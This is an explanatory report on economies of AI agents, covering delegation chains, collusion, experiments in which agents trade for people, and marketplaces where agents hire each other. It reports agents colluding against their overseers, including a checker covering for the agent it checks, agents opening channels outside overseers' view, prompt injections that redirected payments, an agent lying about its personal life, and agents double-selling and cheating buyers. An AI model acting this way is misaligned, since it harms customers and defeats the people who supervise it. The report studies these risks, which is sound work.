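# AI agents that hire, sponsor and depend on one another: agent economies, collusion and oversight

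## What an economy of AI agents is, and what collusion means in it

An agent economy is a set of linked markets or networks in which AI agents exchange work, goods, information or money with one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, messages or payments. Most agents act for a person, company or public body, which economists call the principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" and "principal" in roughly this way, but acknowledges that the line between an agent and ordinary AI software is not always clear.

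Agents that can deal with each other can also collude, which means cooperating in ways that customers, competitors or human supervisors would not accept. Much of the difficulty is telling collusion apart from the cooperation that makes an agent economy worth having.

### From one request to a chain of dealings

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book a week by the sea. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, works through a case like this. Her assistant, A, wants a certain room on a certain date. So does B, another traveller's assistant, and both have to book through a third agent, C. Each assistant knows what its user cares about (one wants the beach, the other good public transport) and what else its user has asked for. A might therefore let B have the room in return for a payment, which A keeps for a later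 request that matters more to its user. The woman sees the result of her request, but not the negotiation, the payment or the decision about which of her wishes to trade away.

Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to carry it out, and it rarely stops at the first agent. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent whose task needs capabilities or resources beyond its own must delegate in turn. This creates a delegation chain, in which Agent 1 answers the user but relies on Agent 2, which relies on Agent 3, and so on. Some links in the chain are not agents. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a bank delegates to an AI agent that depends on a language model, a data provider, a wallet operator and perhaps another agent, each running on software that other companies control.

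*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares the objective U that each delegate d pursues with W, the welfare of its principal. The difference, D = U − W, captures the agency cost, which is what the principal stands to lose because the delegate pursues a slightly different objective. In a chain, every delegate takes its instructions from an immediate predecessor, but the welfare that counts is that of the ultimate principal. Agent 4 takes its instructions from Agent 3, while its ultimate principal is the woman who wanted a holiday, so it can do exactly what Agent 3 asked and still fail her.

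No employment contract covers every contingency, so an employee always has room to do something the employer didn't want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the instructions and rewards that shape an AI agent as incomplete contracts of the same kind. They add that an agent's goals are harder to know than an employee's, because machine learning leaves them so opaque that even the designer can't be sure what the agent is optimising.

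### Why agents would trade at all

Agents have reason to pay one another because they differ in their tools, data, computing power and budgets, and in what their principals allow them to access. They would differ in these ways even if they were all equally clever. A research agent may need a simulator that belongs to another company. A robot can only be in one place, so Tomašev and colleagues imagine it paying a second robot nearby to do a job. They also imagine the second robot paying an online agent for information about whether the offered price is fair. Once agents earn money for particular contributions, they also have a reason to specialise, as people do.

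Economists have mixed expectations of AI agents in markets. Hadfield and Koh start from the exchange economy of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, a mathematical model in which frictionless trade ends at a point where nobody can gain without making someone else worse off. Agents that compare prices and research products at almost no cost bring real markets closer to that ideal. But an agent buys what it thinks its principal wants, and it will sometimes be wrong. Even if prices stay the same, the principal then ends up with the wrong basket of goods. If enough agents are wrong, prices also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this distortion in prices disappears if each buyer is too small to move prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

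The assumption that agents act independently looks weak. If a million shoppers use copies of one assistant, they will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Hadfield and Koh raise the same worry about firms that install copies of one agent.

Easy search is also less useful when the searcher doesn't know exactly what it is looking for. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" of people look for a good match among an unlimited number of other clones. When people differ along enough dimensions, small errors in the clones lead to worse matches than a person would get by meeting just two candidates in person.

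Bargaining raises a different problem. A principal often benefits from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is, and with AI agents the principal can, at least in theory, choose how stubborn the negotiator will be. If everyone chooses a stubborn one, deals that would have benefited both sides collapse. Some people will also have better negotiators than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users.

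Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, haggling and enforcing the deal, which a firm avoids by doing the work in-house. AI agents lower those costs, which should lead to more small trades between separate parties. But they also lower the costs of running a large firm. Hadfield and Koh point out that the usual limits on a firm's growth, such as slow communication and employees who would rather not work, seem to apply to humans and not to AI agents. So the same technology could produce many tiny traders or a few giant firms. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* adds that agents make it easier to find a service and pay for it, but that verifying what the agents did is a new cost. Nobody knows yet what the net effect will be, which matters for collusion because it is easier among few sellers than among many.

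### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact a "sandbox economy", and they sort such economies along two dimensions. One is origin. An agent economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, and emergent if it grew as a side effect of many people adopting agents. The other is permeability, the degree to which events in the agent economy and in the human economy affect each other. A test market with play money and no outside customers is intentional and close to impermeable. An assistant that spends its owner's money in ordinary shops belongs to an economy that is emergent and permeable. (The word "sandbox" fits that last case badly. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully permeable, emergent sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy, and they keep the word because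 it reminds the reader that there are alternatives.)

They expect the emergent and permeable kind by default. People and companies adopt agents because each one is useful on its own, and shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol let agents connect with each other and with outside tools. An economy can form this way without anyone deciding to create one. Keeping it separate would require a great many parties to act at once, because permeability depends on everyone's choices and no single actor controls it. A company that walled off its own agents would put itself at a disadvantage while the economy around it stayed open. A perfectly sealed agent economy would also be useless, because agents eventually have to do things outside it, such as book a real room.

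This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it leaves room for exceptions. Tomašev and colleagues think that high-risk sectors may require agents to pass through a sealed test environment first, and that a separate currency for agents could give partial insulation. They want to stop failures among agents from spreading to the real economy. Their warning example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. They treat the algorithms as the likely trigger, while Hadfield and Koh, who put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, say only that the algorithms probably made it worse. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents and were connected directly to the real economy.

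Permeability also affects whether people get hurt when agents misbehave. An agent that cheats its trading partners in a sealed test produces an interesting result, but the same behaviour in a permeable economy is fraud that harms real people.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of third parties or against the wishes of their overseers. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists. Most definitions mention secrecy, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration that gets around the rules or goals of a system's designer. But requiring secrecy would exclude two shops that keep their prices high by watching each other's websites, since they hide nothing. Requiring intent is also a problem, because it is hard to say what a simple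 pricing algorithm intends. Hammond and colleagues use "unwanted cooperation", which covers these cases, but someone must still decide whose wishes count. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a general mathematical definition for learning agents that see only part of the game they are playing.

In explicit collusion, agents reach an agreement by exchanging messages. Agents that run on language models can do this in plain English. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists such natural-language cartels as a separate type, alongside coordination that agents learn from each other's behaviour.

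Tacit collusion can hold without any agreement or message between sellers. Suppose two sellers each earn a profit of 50 a week if both charge a high price, and nothing if both charge the competitive price. A seller who undercuts takes the full 100 for one week, but then the rival cuts its price too and the profit is gone. If a seller values next week's money at δ times this week's, keeping the high price is worth 50/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 100, so keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Software can detect a price cut and respond within a minute instead of a week, and undercutting a rival that does this earns almost nothing, even for an impatient seller.

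*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which collusion among humans tends to last. It helps if there are few participants and they meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. It also helps if newcomers find it hard to enter the market and regulators aren't looking closely.

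Hammond and colleagues warn that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for AI agents. Two agents might set the same price because they run on the same model, without having talked or even watched each other. One of them could also reason that its rival is practically a copy of itself and will make the same choice, so it should choose the high price. The customer pays the same either way, but an investigator would find neither an agreement nor a pattern of moves and responses.

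### Two kinds of victim

In a market the agents ought to compete, so cooperation between competitors is itself the offence, and the victims are customers or rivals outside the arrangement. The best-known example from outside the laboratory is German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to collude, though this is an inference from margins and nobody observed an agreement. Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling agents could attract buyers because its agents happen to keep prices high together.

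Collusion against overseers is different, because the agents are often supposed to cooperate, but towards another aim. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams of agents that share an assigned objective. A coalition of two or more members keeps working with the team but steers it towards a hidden objective of their own, and the team does worse on the assigned one. The victim is whoever deployed the team. Collusion is more dangerous when one agent's job is to check another. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to test, criticise or supervise a second, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these proposals rely on the two not cooperating. If the checker covers for the agent it checks, the humans are worse off than with no checker, because they believe they are protected.

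The two kinds of collusion also differ in who has a reason to complain. A shop whose pricing agent colludes with a competitor's makes more money, so the shop may prefer not to investigate, and detecting market collusion probably requires an outside investigator. A company whose agents collude against its own supervision is harmed, so it will pay to detect the collusion if it can.

### Why good cooperation and collusion look alike

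Go back to the holiday. A and B both wanted the room, A withdrew, and B paid A for withdrawing. Tomašev and colleagues present this as a benefit of agent markets, and for the two travellers it is one. But now let A and B be builders who bid for a public contract. One bidder pays the other to stand aside, and the client pays more for lack of a second offer. Cartel investigators call that bid-rigging. The messages and the payment could be identical. The difference lies in whether the party on the other side was entitled to competition between the two, and no log of what the agents said to each other contains that fact. (It isn't even obvious that the hotel has no complaint.)

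Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. They argue that an investigator needs a baseline for how honest competition would look in each domain, and they admit that nobody has one for new applications. Coordination is also easy to confuse with correlation, because agents with similar training data will often act alike. Strange prices alone prove little. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, which almost certainly profited no one.

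Examining agents one at a time doesn't help much with any of this. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact, and they ran a small experiment to show what such tests can miss. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When the two models were put together in simulation, they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model had learned a good rule, and the failure came from combining them. The experiment used old models (versions of GPT-3.5), and it shows a failure to cooperate, not collusion.

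With collusion the gap is wider, because there may be nothing to find in any single agent. Idowu and colleagues observe that an agent can learn its part in a collusive pattern without any internal state that amounts to knowing about the pattern, so questioning that agent would reveal nothing. A harmless explanation is just as hard to confirm from one side. An inspector who sees only that A gave up a room for money can't tell whether A made a fair bargain or took a bribe. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) treats finding a colluding group of unknown membership as a statistical problem that requires joint inference over many agents. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents, and 20 agents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. The investigator also has to be able to see the agents' dealings,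 which isn't possible when agents set up their own channels, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

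## Agents that trade for people: Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace

An agent can fail the person it represents without colluding with anyone, by bargaining badly or believing what a seller tells it. Two experiments measured such failures in markets where agents did both the buying and the selling. Anthropic's Project Deal involved real people and their belongings, while Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace was a simulation.

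### A week of trading among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for a week in December 2025 at its San Francisco office, with 69 employees who volunteered. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

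The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary English. The employees couldn't step in and the agents couldn't consult them, a setup Anthropic says no one should use in practice. The agents listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to swap the goods.

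The agents sometimes did things a human would not have done. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had filled in a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, so every trade by a Haiku agent was simulated and nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

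### What a weaker agent cost

In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals and got better prices when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets, and estimated that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Gaps this large would be unlikely if the model made no difference (p = 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers). The average price was about $20, so using the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price.

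Anthropic's best example is the sale of a broken folding bicycle, about ten years old. The owner's Opus agent suggested $75. The buyer's agent, which talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy at the buyer's request, had already told the whole channel that it had up to $100 to spend. It offered $55, and the two agents settled on $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. The $27 gap is about ten times the average effect, so this sale is not typical.

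Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model in the item-by-item comparison, so some of it may reflect which items those pairs happened to trade. Anthropic acknowledges that the item-by-item estimate has a weakness too, because it could randomize which model each agent used but not which deals the agents made. If Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, the estimate overstates how much better they haggled.

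Users apparently couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Some participants had asked for hard bargaining, while others wanted to seem nice to their coworkers. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

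Other work suggests that instructions do matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Anthropic admits that its result is somewhat in tension with this. Both findings could be true, since Anthropic tested only aggressiveness and had Claude judge from the interviews which people had asked for an aggressive agent.

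There is better evidence that stronger models have an advantage. Anthropic notes that its result resembles the one in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had pairs of agents haggle over real consumer products. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated online shop for a year and measures how much of the available bargaining room they keep when they buy from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 0.811 of it and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, kept 0.596. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so a shop owner who checked only whether the agent had bought the stock would not notice the difference between models.

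### Did anyone notice?

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

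Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness scores support this better than the ranking does. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the ranking could easily have missed a modest preference. People may also have cared more about getting the item they wanted than about paying two dollars less for it.

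However, the participants had more information than a real customer would, because they could compare four outcomes of the same week with the same goods. Outside an experiment, the owner of the bicycle would have $38 and no way to learn about the $65. The problem wouldn't show up in customer satisfaction either, since 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like this.

It is hard to say how far these results carry over to ordinary commerce. The participants were a small group of volunteers who all worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they had little reason to cheat their coworkers over items like ping-pong balls. Anthropic calls the project a pilot and says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Commercial sellers would have stronger incentives to exploit a weak agent, so the price gap could well be larger elsewhere, but the experiment can't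 show that.

### A simulated market with a known best answer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source simulation that uses invented customers and businesses instead of real people, so the researchers could know exactly how well each agent could have done. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

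Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. Satisfaction is all or nothing, and the benefit to the customer is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a plate of flautas costs $11 on average and the customer wants it with live music. Getting both is worth $22, so paying $10 for them leaves a gain of $12. Paying $10 at a restaurant without music is a loss of $10, however good the flautas are.

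The restaurant's listing doesn't include everything, so the agents have to ask. The better models did this fairly well. Even with an ordinary keyword search, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

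When the number of businesses in the search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more and still did worse with a longer list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant businesses fill up the agent's working memory and make it more likely that a bad offer arrives early.

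### Taking the first offer

When three businesses sent offers, the customers' agents nearly always took whichever came first. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* post, which accompanies the paper, gives these rates:

| Customer's model | Took first offer | Took second | Took third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
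| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues put the overall advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. In their results, the preference for first offers was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from offering better food or lower prices.

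The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. If so, the 6.7% for third offers is a single purchase, and a ratio calculated from it could change a lot with a few more runs. Taking the first offer is also reasonable when the businesses are identical, as they were in a companion test of whether an agent prefers the top of a list, because the customer gains nothing by waiting. It costs the customer money when a better offer comes later, but the agent can't know that without waiting.

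Later work treats order effects as a basic obstacle to learning what an agent prefers. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel, objects that *Magentic Marketplace* doesn't isolate which suitable option an agent actually wants, so it interprets a model's choices as preferences only if the model first passes a check for order effects. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that an early offer can also affect prices. In its simulated markets, the first offer varied widely from run to run, but the other side's opening offers clustered around it, even though those agents didn't have to take it into account. A seller who answers first may therefore win the sale and also set the price range for bargaining.

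The evidence is mixed on whether list order affects AI agents' choices. Bansal and colleagues found that the leading models chose businesses at about the same rate wherever they appeared in the search results, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the last of three more than half the time. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour the options they see first. The leading models' lack of position bias in Microsoft's market may not extend to other kinds of shopping.

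### Steering someone else's agent

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some descriptions also contained text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly resistant but did worse under the more forceful version of prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection could make GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B send every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses that merely made up awards or popularity. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's post describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

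These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers wrote the lies themselves. In *Toolflation* (2026), the sellers are also agents, offering software tools for other agents to use, and the buyers run on the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge counted the unsupported claims in the tools' descriptions before and after the sellers revised them. For Instagram tools, the count rose from almost none to about one for every two descriptions with some sellers' models. For Amazon tools, the increase was small. Buyers may therefore encounter exaggerated claims that no human decided to make.

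*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the pull of a marketing cue by the extra price an AI shopper will accept because of it. AI shoppers responded selectively and didn't simply copy human reactions, so neither shops nor consumer watchdogs can assume that what works on people will work on their agents.

### What a finished deal leaves out

If your agent sells your bicycle for $38, you can't tell from the price alone why it sold for that amount. Your agent might have negotiated poorly or accepted the first offer. A buyer might have convinced it that the bicycle was worth less. Your agent might also have colluded with the buyer's agent to keep the price low.

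Anthropic and Microsoft could detect the losses because Anthropic had sold the same items several times and Microsoft knew every restaurant's menu and prices. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not bad incentives. Anyone looking for collusion in a real market has to distinguish it from mistakes like these, usually without a second market for comparison.

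Better records help, but someone has to check them against the facts. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that both bought and sold, and kept track of who really owned what and in which condition. They ran the market for 30 days and then let each of five models take over 20 of the agents for another week. Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Each of those conversations could look perfectly reasonable to someone who read it alone. (The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A site that did would prevent some of this.)

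Wang and colleagues then told the 20 agents to exploit other traders. The share of their sales in which the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised, but which the platform still recorded as complete, rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never held. Earnings and completed sales alone would not show an agent's owner or the platform that buyers had been cheated.

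*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents that negotiated alone with agents whose user took part in the conversation. Across seven bargaining games, the user's participation raised the agent's payout by 13.7% on average. Consulting the user only at the start raised it by 7.0%, and a user who was present but contributed nothing of substance made no difference. Project Deal's short interview with no later contact most resembles the start-only consultation, so its participants might have done better by taking part in the negotiations. The gain varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 5's was only 1.7%, which could be chance.

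Bansal and colleagues want agents to assist people in important transactions rather than replace them. Many people would like that too, but it may cost them money. In the *Choose Your Agent* (2026) experiment, 44% of participants preferred an AI advisor, which leaves the decision to the person, and only 19% preferred a delegate that acts alone, but the delegate produced the largest gains. As in Project Deal, people's preferences about their agents seem to be a poor guide to which arrangement serves them best.

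*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) raises the concern that people with money will use better agents to dominate others. It discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. It also points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it. Matching agents by capability would address the gap between Opus and Haiku, but two copies of the same model could still bargain on very unequal terms if only one knew what the other side could afford. In the negotiations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier that knew more than the purchaser opened higher and conceded less. In one setting the two sides almost never reached a deal, but the effect was uneven, and a small gap in knowledge sometimes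 made little difference.

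## Agents that hire, fund and supervise other agents

An agent that hires another agent can't inspect the work beforehand, so it has to guess whether the other can do it, and afterwards has to judge whether it did. Marketplaces for agent labour try to solve this by holding back payment, settling disputes and keeping ratings. Agents do some of that work too, so a client may end up relying on one agent's judgement of another.

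### One job, from listing to rating

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace called OKX AI to developers on 30 June 2026. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reports that OKX had tested it privately with 50 early providers. A spokesperson compared the marketplace to Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers.

An agent writing a report on the coffee trade might need shipping data it can't get on its own. The job is invented, but the steps are the ones OKX describes. The agent can look for help in either half of OKX's platform. Developers list their agents with services and prices in one half, and agents post jobs in the other, according to the launch announcement quoted in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

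Every agent there has an identity that follows *ERC-8004*, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The identity is a digital token that points to a file with the agent's name, a description of what it does and sometimes its prices. The owner writes that file and can change it, and can also transfer the token to someone else. A client can use the token to recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the token doesn't prove that the agent is good with shipping data.

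OKX (2026) describes the next steps in a set of instructions that developers install for their agents. The client's agent and the provider negotiate over an encrypted channel, and neither needs its user to approve each step. For a standard service, such as a single look-up in a price feed, the client pays immediately. For complex work, it puts the money in escrow, where the platform's software holds it until the work is done. Let's say the two agents agree on $40, which the client pays in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar.

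*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of rules for such jobs. A job is open until the client funds it, and then the provider submits its work. A third party, the evaluator, accepts or rejects the work. Acceptance releases the $40 to the provider, while a rejection or a missed deadline returns it to the client. Only the evaluator can mark the job as completed, so an evaluator that secretly works with the provider can give away the client's money.

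The ERC-8183 proposal was still a draft when OKX joined as a co-author. The existing rules release the whole payment at once, which suits a $40 look-up better than a month of research. OKX says in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that it is adding staged payments for larger jobs, with a check before each stage.

Evaluators have a smaller role on OKX's marketplace, where the client's agent reviews the work and evaluator agents vote only if there is a dispute. They vote by "commit-reveal", in which each evaluator locks in a hidden vote and discloses it later, so none can copy the others. Hiding the votes doesn't help if the evaluators agreed on them beforehand, or if they all run on the same model and misjudge the work in the same way.

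The provider then carries its record to the next job. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* describes these reputations as portable, meaning an agent can take its record elsewhere.

Some of this infrastructure is very new. In May 2026, OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* gave the example of an agent that hires a sub-agent for research and pays it from escrow, but still listed escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon".

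### Who is really buying?

OKX says it has more than 150 million users, but these are customers of the exchange, not agents looking for work. The number of developers who have installed the software for posting and accepting jobs is a better indication of interest. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task*, a page in an independent directory, shows 2,600 installs. In the same directory, OKX's tool for following cryptocurrency markets has 15,900 and its wallet for agents has 14,100, though the job software is newer and has had less time to gain installs. Install counts also don't measure how many jobs are posted or accepted, since a developer might try the software once and never use it again.

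Much larger figures come from Coinbase, another exchange. Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* reports Coinbase's claim that its x402 payment system has processed over 100 million transactions and handles nearly $600 million a year. (The first figure is a running total and the second is a yearly rate, so they can't be used to calculate an average payment.) But x402 was built mostly for agents to pay for services, such as cloud computing. OKX, which has a competing product, describes the existing systems as ways to pay for services that humans set up. A payment of this kind has an agent as the buyer, but it doesn't show that one agent hired another.

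Transaction counts can also mislead. In one of OKX's examples, a developer puts $10 in an agent's wallet and the agent spends it on hundreds of small purchases during the day. If it makes 400 purchases, the ledger records 400 payments averaging 2.5 cents, all resulting from one person's decision to spend $10. A developer who tests a new agent by having it hire another of their own agents also creates a payment that looks like real trade.

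None of these figures distinguishes purchases between agents from tests, self-dealing or people operating agent accounts. The companies that publish them also have a reason to make the market look large. Fortune (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the stablecoin industry is presenting payments between agents as a use case that justifies its whole infrastructure. The marketplaces exist and developers have tried them, but the amount of work agents buy from one another is unknown.

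### What it takes to win work

Research on agents as job seekers has had to rely on theory and simulation. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, start with a client who can't observe an agent's ability, θ, or the effort it chooses, a. The client sees only the value of the finished work, Z, and pays an amount p that can depend on that value. The client's profit is

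Π = Z(θ, a) − p(Z)

and the agent's is

U = p(Z) − c(θ, a)

where c is what the work costs the agent, mainly in computing power.

Suppose careful work is worth $100 to the client and costs the agent $20, while careless work is worth $50 and costs $5. If the client pays a flat $60, the agent earns $40 by being careful and $55 by being careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the client instead pays 60% of the work's value, the agent earns $40 by being careful and only $25 by being careless. The client also faces adverse selection, because a bad agent can apply for the job as easily as a good one.

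Reputation can help with both. An agent that expects to keep working cares about its total future profits, so it may do careful work today even for a flat fee. Zhang and colleagues argue that a successful agent therefore has to judge its own abilities and predict what its competitors will do. It might even accept a badly paid job for what it will learn.

Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments. Two of them later joined Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, to build AI-Work, a simulated market in which agents either bid for jobs or skip a round to train. The market ranks each bid by reputation and price. Apart from a random element, the score is

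S = q^0.6 × (b/p)^0.4

where q is the agent's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, b is the client's budget and p is the price the agent asks. If one agent has a reputation of 0.8 and asks for the full budget, an agent with 0.6 has to ask for less than 65% of it to score higher.

Eight language models competed in this market against two agents that followed fixed rules. On the jobs they won, GPT-OSS-120B asked for an average of 55% of the budget and GPT-5 asked for 74%. GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0% of the market and GPT-5 took 14.2%, and they earned nearly the same amount. Only Llama 4 Maverick did worse than both fixed-rule agents.

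Chiu and colleagues then gave some GPT-5 agents a prompt that made them assess their own abilities, study their rivals and plan over many rounds. They compared these agents with others that used two common prompting methods. One asks the model to reason step by step (chain of thought), and the other has it alternate between reasoning and acting (ReAct). The averages come from 25 markets with 16 agents each:

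| Agent | Market share | Winning price as share of budget | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic prompt | 14.3% | 82% | 2.83 |
| Chain of thought | 9.7% | 77% | 2.97 |
| ReAct | 9.3% | 87% | 2.79 |
| Fixed rule: specialise | 6.6% | 90% | 3.00 |
| Fixed rule: chase the biggest budgets | 3.2% | 80% | 3.36 |

The strategic agents won about 1.5 times the market share of agents with the usual prompts, but their reputation was no better. They seem to have gained mainly by choosing when to bid, what to bid on and how much to ask. The agents with the best reputation had the smallest share, so a client could not take a large share as proof of good work.

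Part of the advantage could have come from hints about the market in the prompt. When Chiu and colleagues tested the reasoning structure and the hints separately, agents got a 6.2% share with the structure alone and 5.0% with the hints alone, compared with 7.9% with both and 4.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The strategic agents also adapted to a simulated recession by training in 25.3% of rounds, up from 8.9% in normal times. But one agent's share comes at the expense of another's, so if every agent used the strategic prompt, the average share wouldn't change.

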